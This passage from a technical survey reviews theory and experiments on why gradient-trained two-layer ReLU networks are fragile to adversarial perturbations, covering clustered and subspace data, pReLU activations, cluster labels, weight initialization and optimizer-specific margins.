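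The proof shows that a KKT point behaves like the linear predictor in this respect. Each neuron's weights are again a sum of training inputs, with multipliers λᵢ and activation indicators sᵢⱼ. In the 2022 setting, every example had a score of exactly 1, which fixed the size of the individual terms. Here some examples may score above 1 and have a multiplier of zero, so the proof bounds only the total of the terms in each cluster.

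For cluster q, let P_q be the sum of λᵢ vⱼ² sᵢⱼ over its examples and over the neurons with positive output weights. Let N_q be the same sum over the neurons with negative output weights. No P_q or N_q can exceed about 1.3/d, because otherwise some example on the margin would have a score above 1. If cluster q has label +1, P_q must be at least about 0.29/d, because the cluster's examples must have scores of at least 1 and the other clusters can contribute at most 1/8. The same lower bound holds for N_q if the label is −1. So every cluster contributes substantially to the neurons whose output weights have the same sign as its label.

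These bounds imply that the network classifies new data accurately. A new example with label +1 has an inner product of about d with the training inputs in its own cluster, so those inputs raise the output by at least 0.27. The other clusters can lower it by at most 1/8 through the neurons with positive output weights and 1/8 through the other neurons, or 0.25 in total. The output is therefore at least 0.02, and the factor of 10 in the assumption keeps this lower bound positive.

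The attack works as in 2022, now with u = Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ. The output at a new example is at most 2 in absolute value. If the example has label +1, then once the opposing neurons have reached their thresholds, a step of −ηu lowers the output by at least about η/4 for every cluster with label −1. There are at least ck such clusters, so η ≈ 12/(ck) is enough to bring the output from 2 to −1. For orthogonal means u has length √(kd), and the perturbation therefore has length

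12/(ck)·√(kd) = 12√d/(c√k).

These constants make the bound weak at ordinary sizes. With balanced labels it is 24√(d/k), which is less than half the distance between two orthogonal means only when k exceeds about a thousand clusters. With that many clusters and σ = 1/√d, the assumption requires d above roughly 580,000. But the √(d/k) rate cannot be improved, because for orthogonal means with negligible noise, the best linear classifier has an input margin of √(d/k), and the Lipschitz bound guarantees half of that at a global maximum of the parameter margin.

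### One perturbation for many networks

The 2022 perturbation was a sum of training inputs, so it worked across networks trained on the same examples. Frei and colleagues build their perturbation z from the cluster means and labels, and its length depends only on constants of the distribution. The same z therefore works against networks of different widths trained on separate samples from that distribution. An attacker who can estimate the means can construct z without access to the network or its training set.

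The perturbation is universal and transfers between networks because the KKT conditions force every trained network to rely on all the clusters. The direction that combines the clusters is therefore adversarial for each network, with its sign depending on the label.

### How far the clusters resemble real data

Frei and colleagues defend clusters as a fair test because no classifier can be robust if examples with different labels lie close together. If the clusters are well separated, a lack of robustness must come from the training method instead. They also say that the cluster means need only have roughly equal lengths and that the noise need not be Gaussian.

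The limit on correlations is harder to meet. With ten clusters, as many as CIFAR-10 has classes, the assumption requires the cosines between cluster means to be below 0.01 in absolute value. If each class formed one cluster of the same size, subtracting the overall mean from the data would not help, because ten vectors of equal length that add up to zero have an average pairwise cosine of −1/9. The assumption also limits the noise. At σ = 1, even two clusters with orthogonal means need about 1.4 million input dimensions.

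The assumption also makes the data linearly separable with high probability, because the sign of u·x gives the correct label. Practical image data sets are not this simple. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for many more clusters, including data that no linear classifier separates. They leave open whether KKT points also generalize well on separable data without clusters.

Even when the data is clustered, robustness depends on the network. Work from 2024 obtains robust networks on such data by changing the activation function or the labels.

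### Data on a subspace

Melamed and colleagues assume only that all inputs lie in a linear subspace P of dimension d − ℓ. They make no assumption about clusters, correlations or the number of examples. An attacker can move an input in the ℓ directions orthogonal to P. This brings the input no closer to any example of the other class, so ideally the prediction would stay the same.

Their network is f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼ·x), with h neurons and no biases. The output weights are fixed at ±1/√h with random signs. The hidden weights start as Gaussian values with variance 1/d, a standard choice. Gradient descent or stochastic gradient descent then trains them on the logistic loss.

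The gradient of the output with respect to wⱼ is

vⱼ·x if the neuron is active on x, and 0 otherwise.

Every update is therefore a combination of training inputs, which have no component orthogonal to P. Gradient descent changes only the part of wⱼ inside P and leaves the orthogonal part, ŵⱼ, at its random starting value. Since ŵⱼ has no effect on the network's output for inputs in P, it doesn't affect the training loss.

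It does affect inputs that leave P. If a of the h neurons are active at x, the gradient of the output with respect to the input has an orthogonal part of length at least

√(aℓ/(2hd)),

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). With half the neurons active and ℓ = 0.8d, this is 0.45. If the output were linear nearby, an orthogonal move of about 2.2 times the network's output would reach the boundary. Typical inputs have length √d, so for a moderate output this is a small change.

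A large gradient does not prove that such a perturbation exists, because neurons can switch on or off along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore attack along the sum of all the ŵⱼ, with signs chosen to oppose the prediction. Moving along this sum changes the input to each neuron through its own term, of size about ‖ŵⱼ‖² ≈ ℓ/d, and through cross terms of about √(ℓh)/d. If ℓ is large enough compared with h, the neuron's own term wins. The neurons that support the prediction then receive less input and the opposing ones receive more. With high probability, a perturbation of length at most

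8√2·|f(x)|·(h/a′)·√(d/ℓ)

flips the label, where a′ counts the active neurons whose output weights oppose the prediction. One direction works, up to sign, for every input in P.

This proof requires ℓ ≥ 32(h − 1)·log(h²d). For 784 inputs, this condition allows at most three hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation. The gradient bound holds for any width.

Unlike with the cluster perturbation, there is no reason to expect this one to transfer between independently initialized networks. Its direction comes from the random initial weights, and two independent random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal.

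### A failure before the limit

Smorodinsky and colleagues cite the two 2023 papers together as examples of settings where gradient flow leads to KKT points with poor robustness. This is correct for clustered data but not for data on the subspace P. At a KKT point, every wⱼ is a combination of training inputs, so it has no component orthogonal to P. Moving an input any distance orthogonal to P therefore leaves the network's output unchanged.

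Melamed and colleagues prove theorems about networks trained for a finite time, and they list the 2022 theorem's reliance on infinitely long training as one of its restrictions. Their bound on the perturbation is proportional to |f(x)|, which grows without limit as training continues, so the bound eventually exceeds any fixed length. Because ŵⱼ keeps its length while ‖θ‖ grows, its contribution to the direction of θ goes to zero.

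They argue that ordinary training never gets that far. Once every score reaches log²d, the derivative of the logistic loss is at most d^(−log d), too small to matter over any number of steps polynomial in d. So the examples with the lowest score have outputs of at most order log²d, which is much smaller than √d when d is large. At d = 784, however, log²d is 44 and √d is 28, and log²d falls below √d only above about 5,500 dimensions.

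A two-neuron example shows the fading. Take x = (28, 0, 0) with label +1 and −x with label −1, and fix the output weights at 1 and −1. Let the hidden weights be (a, 1, 0) and (−a, 0, 1). The entries of 1 represent the untrained parts, which under the standard initialization have length √(ℓ/d), close to 1 when the data occupy few dimensions. If a starts just above zero, gradient flow on the exponential loss gives both examples the score q = ln(1 + 784t) at time t. Moving an example a distance q orthogonally to the data reaches the boundary, and the input margin over all directions is q/√(1 + q²/784).

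| Time | Score, and distance to the boundary orthogonal to the data | Parameter margin | Input margin | Input margin if the untrained parts are 0.1 instead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 25.8 |
| 1,000 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 12.2 | 27.4 |
| 10⁶ | 20.5 | 11.7 | 16.5 | 27.7 |
| 10¹² | 34.3 | 15.3 | 21.7 | 27.9 |
| Limit | ∞ | 19.8 | 28 | 28 |

In this example the input margin is always √2 times the parameter margin, and it tends to the largest possible value. Training longer therefore eventually makes the network robust, though very slowly. This would not work for clustered data, because the limit itself is fragile there.

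### Smaller initial weights and weight decay

The last column of the table shows a faster remedy. If the hidden weights start with standard deviation β instead of 1/√d, the orthogonal part of the input gradient is at most β√(2aℓ/h), again with high probability. Melamed and colleagues take β = 1/(d√2), which brings the bound below 1/√d. For an output of constant size, the boundary is then at a distance of order √d by a first-order estimate, comparable to the length of the inputs.

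Weight decay, a penalty of ½λ times the squared norm of the weights, has the same effect during training. Each step of size η multiplies ŵⱼ by 1 − ηλ, and no gradient from the data opposes the shrinkage. After T steps, the orthogonal gradient has shrunk by a factor of (1 − ηλ)^T. To bring the gradient below 1/√d, this factor must fall to 1/√(2d). With d = 784, η = 0.02 and λ = 0.005, values from one of their small experiments, this takes about 37,000 steps.

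Both results bound the gradient at the input, and only in directions orthogonal to the data. To test actual attacks, Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks after dividing the first layer's initial weights by various factors. They used random points from a 28-dimensional sphere placed in 784 dimensions, and MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. On 200 points from each data set, projected gradient descent needed larger perturbations when the initial weights were smaller, both for attacks orthogonal to the data and for unrestricted attacks. For attacks confined to the data subspace, the initial scale made almost no difference.

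So a small initialization removes only one of the two sources of fragility. A KKT point can still be fragile within the subspace, as it is for nearly orthogonal or clustered inputs, and the theorems for those inputs do not depend on the starting weights.

### Real images are only roughly flat

To show that real data are close to a subspace, Melamed and colleagues computed how many principal components, the directions along which a data set varies most, account for most of its variance:

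| Data set | Input dimensions | Components for 90% of the variance | Components for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 86 | 153 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 98 | 216 |

The theorem applies only if the data have exactly zero variance outside the subspace. If the data vary even slightly in a direction, the gradient has a component in that direction, and training changes the weights along it. When the variance is tiny, this change is presumably slow, so much of the random initial value may remain after an ordinary training run. The paper does not prove this, and its MNIST experiment does not test it, because projecting the data onto 32 dimensions removes the variance outside the subspace before training.

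Researchers often think of natural images as lying near a curved, low-dimensional surface. The curvature is a further difficulty because a direction orthogonal to the surface at one image may be tangent to it at another, so training can change the weights in every direction. In earlier experiments, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) found that decision boundaries stay close to the data surface on both synthetic and realistic data sets. Melamed and colleagues leave open when a small perturbation orthogonal to a curved surface must exist, and what happens for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations. Their theorems cover only two-layer networks, although a small experiment with five layers showed the same pattern.

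## 2024: how the activation function and the labels change the outcome

On clustered data, every two-layer ReLU network at a KKT point is fragile, although a network with one neuron per cluster can be robust. Two papers studied what the neurons learn on such data and how to make each one learn a single cluster. Min and Vidal (2024) changed the activation function in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, and Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) changed the labels in *Feature Averaging*, both without training on adversarial examples.

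### A normalized power of the ReLU

Min and Vidal's data come from k clusters whose centres μᵢ are mutually orthogonal vectors of length 1, with Gaussian noise of length about α around each centre. Apart from the scale, this is the 2023 cluster model with exactly orthogonal means. They conjecture that gradient flow from very small initial weights leaves a ReLU network with only two directions, the average of the positive centres and the average of the negative ones. Network C of the worked example has this form. To obtain one direction per cluster instead, they replace the ReLU with a function they call pReLU:

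f(θ; x) = Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼ·x)^p / ‖wⱼ‖^(p−1).

When p = 1, this is the ordinary ReLU network without biases. For an input of length 1, each neuron's term equals its ReLU output multiplied by the (p−1)th power of the cosine between wⱼ and x. With p = 3, the term is 75% of the ReLU output for a neuron at 30° to the input and 3% for one at 80°.

Multiplying all the parameters by c multiplies each term by c·c^p/c^(p−1) = c². The network is therefore homogeneous of order 2 for every p, so the theory of margin maximization still applies. Only the dependence on the input changes, since doubling x now multiplies the output by 2^p.

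### The cost of averaging and of separation

Here the training set is the k centres, half with each label. A neuron whose weights point along a unit vector u contributes ±c·σ(u·x)^p to the output, where c = |v|·‖w‖ is its strength. Half the neuron's squared parameter norm, (v² + ‖w‖²)/2, is at least c, with equality when |v| = ‖w‖. The smallest-norm network that fits the data is therefore the one with the smallest total strength.

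The average direction of a class has a cosine of (k/2)^(−1/2) with each of its k/2 centres. A single neuron in that direction needs a strength of (k/2)^(p/2) to give every centre a score of 1. With a separate neuron for each centre, each needs a strength of 1, or k/2 in total. The single neuron therefore needs less total strength than the separate neurons when p is below 2, and more when p is above 2.

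No other network does better than the cheaper of these two. Adding up the scores of one class gives

k/2 ≤ Σⱼ cⱼ Σᵢ σ(uⱼ·μᵢ)^p,

where j runs over the neurons that support the class and i over its centres. The squared cosines of a unit vector with orthogonal centres add up to at most 1. The inner sum is therefore at most 1 for p ≥ 2, and at most (k/2)^(1−p/2) for p < 2. Dividing shows that the total strength is at least k/2 in the first case and (k/2)^(p/2) in the second, which separation and averaging attain.

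For k = 100, the two solutions compare as follows:

| p | Parameter margin, averaged | Parameter margin, separate | ℓ2 input margin, averaged | ℓ2 input margin, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.0007 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

The averaged network compares x with two average directions and predicts the class with the larger inner product. The exponent p does not affect that comparison, so the boundary stays 1/√k from each centre. An attack on the network with separate neurons weakens the example's own neuron and activates neurons of the other class. At p = 1, the shortest attack activates all fifty of them slightly. For p ≥ 2, spreading the perturbation no longer helps, and the shortest attack goes straight towards one centre of the other class and meets the boundary halfway.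 The distance to that point, √2/2 ≈ 0.71, is the largest input margin these data allow.

Maximizing the parameter margin thus gives an input margin of 0.10 for the ReLU and 0.71 for p = 3. At p = 2, the averaged and separate networks have the same parameter margin, but the separate network is seven times as robust.

The gain differs in other norms. If each centre is a coordinate vector, the ℓ∞ input margin is 0.01 for the averaged network and 0.21 for the separate network with p = 3, where the largest possible margin is 0.5. An ℓ∞ attacker can raise all fifty opposing coordinates at once, but this is less effective when p is larger. Both networks reach the largest possible ℓ1 margin, which is 1.

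### How the neurons turn

Gradient flow need not reach the fit with the smallest parameter norm, so Min and Vidal also studied the start of training. When the initial weights are tiny, the network's outputs are close to zero, so all examples contribute equally to the gradient. The neurons then turn towards certain directions long before they grow.

Consider a neuron with a positive output weight, and let u₁ and u₂ be its cosines with two positive centres that activate it. For training data that sit exactly at the centres, Min and Vidal's formula for the rotation implies, up to small errors,

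d/dt log(u₁/u₂) = p·(u₁^(p−2) − u₂^(p−2)).

Suppose u₁ > u₂. At p = 1 the right-hand side is negative, so the two cosines approach each other and the neuron turns towards the average. At p = 3 it is positive, so u₁ grows relative to u₂ and the neuron turns towards a single centre. At p = 2 the ratio stays constant. This threshold is the same as in the parameter-norm calculation because the rotation increases the sum of the uᵢ^p over the positive centres, and that sum determines how small a norm a neuron needs to fit its class.

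The 2024 paper states its results more cautiously. Its theorem on the rotation covers p = 1 and p ≥ 3. With p = 1, a positive neuron that is close to the average of the positive centres stays close to it during the early phase. With p ≥ 3, a neuron that starts away from the average never comes close to it, while one that is close to a single centre stays there. The conjecture about the trained network covers p = 1 and exponents from 3 up to an unspecified limit. Some limit is necessary because a large exponent leaves almost no gradient. A random neuron in 1,000 dimensions has a typical cosine of 0.03 with an input, so its output is a thousandth of the ReLU output at p = 3 and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the ReLU output at p = 10.

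Another theorem confirms the table's input margins for noisy data, but only for the two ideal classifiers, not for trained networks. When d/α² is much larger than k² log k, the averaged ReLU classifier fails on nearly all new examples under attacks of radius slightly above 1/√k. The separate classifier with any p ≥ 2 withstands nearly all attacks of radius slightly below √2/2.

To test the conjecture, Min and Vidal trained networks with 2,000 neurons on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, six of them positive. The initial weights had a standard deviation of 10⁻⁷, and they repeated the training ten times at each noise level. With p = 1, the neurons that contributed most to the output pointed along the two class averages. With p = 3, they pointed along the ten centres, and the network was much more robust. A second experiment with twenty clusters gave the same pattern, and the ReLU network was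 less robust than with ten, as expected from the factor 1/√k.

### A proof for exponents above 2

Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved the conjecture for pReLU when p > 2, the same threshold as in the cost calculation. They also show that no classifier can withstand attacks of radius √2/2 on these data. With balanced classes, such attacks cause errors on at least half of new examples. The trained network withstands attacks of radius √2/2 minus a term of order α^(2/p), ignoring logarithmic factors, so it is nearly as robust as possible when the noise is small.

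The proof follows the network for a finite time and uses the squared loss, under which the weights stay bounded, so it does not use the max-margin problem. It requires each neuron to start either clearly closer to one centre of its class than to the others or clearly inactive on all of them, and every centre needs at least one neuron that starts closest to it. Random initialization in high dimension does not meet these conditions, because all the cosines between neurons and centres are close to zero. The initial scale also has to shrink like α^(8k), which is 10⁻⁸⁰ before constants for α = 0.1 and ten clusters. In a simulation with those values, a network with random initial weights at a scale of 10⁻⁷ still converged to the robust classifier, though its neurons took longer to align than neurons that started nearer the centres.

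In another simulation, with twenty clusters in 2,000 dimensions, pReLU with p = 3 came close to the optimal robustness. Two-layer and four-layer ReLU networks, a network with the tanh activation and a linear classifier were all much less robust. The pReLU network was no longer robust when the standard deviation of its initial weights rose from 0.01 to 0.5. Min and Vidal attribute this loss of robustness to the effect that Melamed and colleagues described, since clusters with little noise lie close to a subspace.

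### The same functions with a different parameter norm

Another experiment in the 2025 paper isolates the effect of the parameterization. It removes the normalization from the pReLU network, which gives Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼ·x)^p. The two networks can compute exactly the same functions, because vⱼ can absorb the factor ‖wⱼ‖^(p−1). But the network without normalization did not become robust when trained in the same way with p = 3.

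The squared norms of the weights may explain this. The unnormalized network is homogeneous of order p + 1, and a neuron of strength c = |v|·‖w‖^p needs a squared norm proportional to c^(2/(p+1)). In the same units, one averaging neuron with strength (k/2)^(p/2) needs a squared norm of (k/2)^(p/(p+1)), and k/2 separate neurons need a total of k/2. Averaging needs the smaller squared norm at every exponent. For p = 3 and k = 100, the squared norms are 18.8 and 50, whereas with the normalization they are 354 and 50. Each function has the same input margin in both parameterizations, but the order of the two functions' parameter margins is reversed.

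This comparison concerns the fit with the smallest parameter norm. It does not prove that training reaches the averaged solution, and with these weights the neurons can grow while their directions are still changing.

### pReLU on images

Min and Vidal also trained networks with 500 neurons to tell even from odd MNIST digits, so that each class contains five digits as natural clusters. They subtracted the mean image and normalized the result, which makes images of different digits nearly uncorrelated or negatively correlated. Robustness against ℓ∞ attacks rose with p. They found the same when the networks had to recognize the individual digits, and tested their MNIST networks in three norms. The table gives accuracy under attack, averaged over five runs:

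| Attack | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| ℓ∞, size 0.05 | 51.2% | 84.4% | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| ℓ∞, size 0.1 | 4.0% | 34.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |
| ℓ2, size 1 | 30.1% | 64.0% | 72.6% | 77.5% |
| ℓ2, size 2 | 0.7% | 10.1% | 16.5% | 23.9% |
| ℓ1, size 5 | 50.0% | 74.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| ℓ1, size 10 | 9.8% | 29.4% | 35.4% | 40.2% |

The gains in robustness are large, and accuracy on unmodified images barely falls. However, the gains may not come from the mechanism in the theory. Most of the improvement occurs between p = 1 and p = 2, whereas the theory predicts a change of solution above 2. The ℓ1 results also improve, although averaging does no harm in ℓ1 when the centres are coordinate vectors. These runs used the Adam optimizer and initial weights of ordinary size, and the neurons did not learn individual digits. Min and Vidal did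 observe that the hidden representations had a higher stable rank for larger p, meaning they spread over more directions, and conjecture that this explains the robustness. Because robustness was measured with attacks, the figures are upper estimates.

In a third experiment, Min and Vidal used a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet to turn photographs from the Caltech-256 data set into feature vectors, which cluster by object category. They grouped the categories into ten arbitrary classes and trained pReLU networks with 2,000 neurons on the features. Both accuracy and robustness increased with p.

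### Feature averaging after finitely many steps

Li and colleagues proved the other half of the conjecture, that ReLU networks average the cluster centres, an effect they call feature averaging. Their data follow the 2023 cluster model, with exactly orthogonal centres of length √d and noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. The network has biases and fixed output weights of equal size, half positive and half negative. They train the hidden layer by gradient descent on the logistic loss, starting from small random weights.

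With high probability, the weight vector of every positive neuron is then close to

λ·Σᵢ μᵢ/d, summed over the positive clusters,

with one common factor λ that depends on the time. The negative neurons have the corresponding form, and all biases stay small. The network classifies nearly all new examples correctly and nearly none under attacks of a size of order √(d/k).

Unlike the 2023 theorem on clusters, this one requires a small initialization, but it assumes neither a KKT limit nor a network that already fits the data. It holds from about 1/η steps, where η is the step size, until a time that grows exponentially with √k, up to logarithms. It therefore applies long before the parameter margin nears its limit, which it approaches only at the rate 1/log t. The fragility is present soon after training starts, so stopping early would not avoid it.

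The logistic loss keeps the clusters' shares equal. At the start all scores are near zero, so every cluster exerts an equally large gradient on the neurons that are active on it. If one cluster's share later falls below the others, its examples have lower scores and therefore larger gradients, which raise its share again.

This result seems to differ from that of Kou and colleagues, in which each neuron stayed active only on the random half of its class's inputs that activated it at the start. The noise probably explains the difference. When a neuron's inner product with a cluster's centre is negative by one standard deviation of the noise, about 16% of the cluster's examples still activate the neuron. Training on these examples moves the neuron towards the centre until the whole cluster activates it. This cannot happen when the cluster is a single example.

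The assumptions are far from practice, since they require the dimension to be at least of order k¹⁰ and the number of examples at least of order k⁷. For ten clusters, that means 10¹⁰ dimensions and 10⁷ examples, ignoring constants. However, the effect also appears at much smaller sizes in an experiment on synthetic data. Li and colleagues trained ten neurons for 100 steps on 1,000 examples with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions. Each neuron ended up with nearly equal cosines to the five centres of its own class and much smaller cosines to the other five. Exact averaging would give cosines of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 and 0, respectively.

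They found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 after merging the first five categories into one class and the last five into the other. They replaced the final layer of a pretrained ResNet-18 with a two-layer network of 30 neurons and trained only those two layers. The original network had learned to distinguish all ten categories, so its features were already clustered. The experiment therefore shows that the last layers average clusters when clusters are present, but not that a network trained on two labels from the beginning would form them.

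### Labels for individual clusters

The second remedy keeps the ReLU but uses more detailed labels, which identify the cluster of each training example. The network has k outputs, each the average of its own small group of ReLU neurons, and gradient descent minimizes the cross-entropy. The softmax function converts the outputs to probabilities, and the binary prediction is the class whose clusters have the larger total probability.

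Li and colleagues prove that each neuron's weights converge in direction to the centre of a single cluster. The resulting binary classifier withstands attacks of order √d in size, which is the best possible order. They make the same assumptions about the data and the initial weights as in the theorem on averaging.

The labels do not force this outcome. Li and colleagues construct a counterexample in which the neuron for cluster i points along μᵢ plus the sum of all the centres with the same binary label. This network identifies every cluster correctly with a very small loss, yet attacks of order √(d/k) defeat the binary classifier derived from it. One reason training avoids this network is that its norm is larger than necessary. At the centre of cluster i, output i must exceed every other output by the required gap. The other outputs are never negative, so output i must be at least as large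 as the gap, and the smallest weight vector that achieves this points along μᵢ alone. For balanced classes, the counterexample needs k/2 + 3 times the squared norm for the same gap. A direction shared by a whole class helped keep the norm small when the network had a single score for the class, but it does not help distinguish clusters within the class.

Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of labels by training networks on two and on ten classes and attacking the binary predictions of both with projected gradient descent in ℓ2. They used the synthetic data, even and odd MNIST digits, and the two merged classes of CIFAR-10, training a ResNet-18 from scratch for each image task. As the perturbations grew, the networks trained with ten labels were more accurate under attack on all three data sets.

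In these tests they obtained the binary prediction from the ten-class network by adding the five positive outputs and subtracting the five negative ones, without the softmax. This probably understates the benefit. On the synthetic data, ignoring noise, the boundary is 17.5 from each centre for an averaged network and 22.6 for separate neurons with added outputs. With the softmax, the distance approaches the maximum of 39.2 as the weights grow, because the largest output then determines the prediction.

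With either cluster labels or a pReLU activation with p above 2, the fit with the smallest parameter norm also keeps the clusters apart, so maximizing the parameter margin on these data also gives a large input margin.

### When clusters are correlated

The threshold at p = 2 depends on the centres being orthogonal. Suppose the centres of one class have a pairwise cosine of β and remain orthogonal to those of the other class. Their average is then closer to each of them, and a single neuron along it needs a strength of only ((k/2)/(1 + (k/2 − 1)β))^(p/2). Separate neurons still need about k/2 in total. For k = 100, the single neuron needs less total strength once β exceeds about 0.055 for p = 3, or about 0.12 for p = 4. Separate neurons thus keep their advantage at higher correlations when p is larger, but clusters of real data within one class can easily exceed either value.

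A similar transition occurs in regression. *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (Simsek et al., 2025) studies networks that have to recover k hidden directions from data. Suppose all pairs of directions have the same inner product. If it is below a threshold of the form c/(c + k), the solution that averages the directions is a saddle point, which training can leave. Above the threshold, this solution is a minimum.

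At the other extreme, inputs with the same label are all positively correlated and inputs with different labels are negatively correlated. *Neural Collapse Under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks for Orthogonally Separable Data* (Min et al., 2025) proves that in this case, gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network leads to neural collapse, in which the hidden representations of each class concentrate around a single point.

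Raw images rarely form nearly orthogonal clusters, but the features of a pretrained network may come closer, as in the Caltech-256 experiment. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) bases robustness certificates on this kind of approximate cluster structure.

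## 2024–2026: optimizers that maximize other parameter margins

Changing the optimizer can replace the Euclidean norm with a different one, whereas a different activation function or finer labels can change which network has the smallest Euclidean norm. For linear classifiers, steepest descent in a given norm maximizes the smallest score relative to that norm. Work since 2024 extends this result to homogeneous networks and to commonly used optimizers. Most of these studies measure only parameters, but one study of adversarial training tested the effect on attacked inputs.

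### Steepest descent in any norm

*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) proves the general theorem. It makes the same assumptions as Lyu and Li's theorem, but the parameters follow steepest descent in an arbitrary norm ‖·‖, with infinitely small steps. Once the total exponential loss 𝓛 is below 1, the smoothed margin log(1/𝓛)/‖θ‖^L, measured in the optimizer's own norm, never decreases. Every limit point of θ/‖θ‖ is the direction of a KKT point of the max-margin problem in that norm. An earlier version, published in 2025, guaranteed ordinary KKT points only for norms whose square is smooth, which excluded coordinate descent and sign descent.

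The proof that the margin rises is shorter than Lyu and Li's. Let g be the dual norm of the loss gradient. Steepest descent moves the parameters at speed g and lowers the loss at the rate g². Euler's identity gives θ·(−∇𝓛) ≥ L𝓛 log(1/𝓛), and the left-hand side is at most ‖θ‖g by the definition of the dual norm. Hence

d/dt log log(1/𝓛) = g²/(𝓛 log(1/𝓛)) ≥ L·g/‖θ‖ ≥ L·d/dt log ‖θ‖.

The last step holds because the norm cannot grow faster than the parameters move. The difference between the two ends is the growth rate of the logarithm of the smoothed margin. The argument works only if the optimizer's steps and the margin are measured in the same norm, so it does not show, for example, that sign descent raises the Euclidean margin.

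The KKT conditions show what kind of network each optimizer tends to find. Let the pull on a parameter be its component of Σᵢ λᵢ∇qᵢ, the weighted sum of the score gradients.

- Gradient descent (ℓ2): each parameter equals its pull.
- Coordinate descent (ℓ1): all non-zero parameters have pulls of the same size, and no parameter has a larger one. This favours few non-zero weights.
- Sign descent (ℓ∞): a parameter smaller than the largest one has no pull at all, so weights tend towards equal size.
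- Spectral descent: the norm is the largest spectral norm of any layer, where a matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. Each step replaces all the non-zero singular values of a layer's gradient with the same number.

Tsilivis and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on data labelled by a smaller, sparse network. Over 20 runs, gradient, coordinate and sign descent each reached the largest average margin in its own norm. Coordinate descent also produced more networks with high test accuracy. Its bias late in training apparently wasn't the reason, since switching from gradient to coordinate descent after the network had fitted the training data brought only a marginal improvement. These experiments measured accuracy on ordinary inputs and did not include adversarial attacks.

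### One margin with two names

For a linear classifier, sign descent maximizes minᵢ yᵢ w·xᵢ/‖w‖∞, which is the input margin against ℓ1 perturbations, not ℓ∞ ones. Papers differ on whether to call this the ℓ1 or the ℓ∞ margin. *Flavors of Margin* names each margin after the dual norm and notes in a footnote that this departs from established usage. Gronich and Vardi (2026), who also co-wrote that paper, name it after the parameter norm in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*. A 2024 theorem by Zhang and co-workers about Adam on linear classifiers is therefore described as a bias towards the ℓ1 margin in the first paper and the ℓ∞ margin in the second.

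| Optimizer | Parameter norm it keeps small | Name in *Flavors of Margin* | Name in Gronich and Vardi's convention | Perturbations that matter for a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | ℓ1 | ℓ∞ margin | ℓ1 margin | ℓ∞ |
| Gradient descent | ℓ2 | ℓ2 margin | ℓ2 margin | ℓ2 |
| Sign descent | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 margin | ℓ∞ margin | ℓ1 |
| Spectral descent | Spectral | Spectral margin | Spectral margin | Nuclear norm (sum of singular values) |

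In the last row, *Flavors of Margin* uses the parameter norm, contrary to its own rule. Below, "ℓ∞ parameter margin" always means the smallest score divided by a power of the parameters' ℓ∞ norm.

### What these margins guarantee about inputs

Consider a two-layer ReLU network with k hidden neurons and d inputs, in which no parameter exceeds M in absolute value. Neuron j can change the output by at most |vⱼ|·‖wⱼ‖₂ per unit of Euclidean distance. Since |vⱼ| ≤ M and ‖wⱼ‖₂ ≤ √d·M, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most k√d·M². Dividing the smallest score by this bound gives

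ℓ2 input margin ≥ (ℓ∞ parameter margin) / (k√d).

With 1,000 neurons and 784 inputs, the factor here is 1/28,000, whereas the corresponding factor for the Euclidean parameter margin is 2 for any width and input dimension. The bound on the slope can't be improved in general, because a network whose weights all equal M attains it wherever all its neurons are active. The factor is 1/k for ℓ1 perturbations and 1/(kd) for ℓ∞ perturbations.

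Wider networks can also have larger ℓ∞ parameter margins, because the limit M applies to each parameter separately. Let m₁ be the largest ℓ1 input margin of any linear classifier through the origin. Spreading that classifier evenly over an even number k of neurons gives an ℓ∞ parameter margin of k·m₁/2. A network with the largest possible ℓ∞ parameter margin therefore has an ℓ1 input margin of at least m₁/2 and an ℓ2 input margin of at least m₁/(2√d). Neither bound depends on the width k, but the ℓ2 bound includes a factor of 1/√d, where d is the input dimension.

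The other two norms give bounds without either factor. Under ℓ∞ perturbations, the slope is at most Σⱼ |vⱼ|·‖wⱼ‖₁ ≤ ‖θ‖₁²/4, so the ℓ∞ input margin is at least four times the ℓ1 parameter margin. Under ℓ2 perturbations, the slope is at most the spectral norm of the hidden weight matrix W times the ℓ2 norm of v, so the ℓ2 input margin is at least the spectral parameter margin.

A bound without k or d can still be far below the largest possible input margin. In the earlier example of 100 orthogonal inputs of length 10, half with each label, network C has one neuron per class. Without biases, it has the largest Euclidean parameter margin, but its ℓ2 input margin is 1, while the ceiling is 7.07. Network C also has the largest ℓ1 parameter margin. The 50 scores of a class sum to at least 50 and at most 10·Σⱼ |vⱼ|·‖wⱼ‖₁ over the neurons that support the class, and satisfying this with the smallest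 ℓ1 norm requires putting all the weight into one neuron per class. Coordinate descent is suited to ℓ∞ attacks on a linear classifier, but its ideal solution here has an ℓ∞ input margin of 0.1, when 5 is possible. Spreading C evenly over all the neurons also attains the largest ℓ∞ parameter margin.

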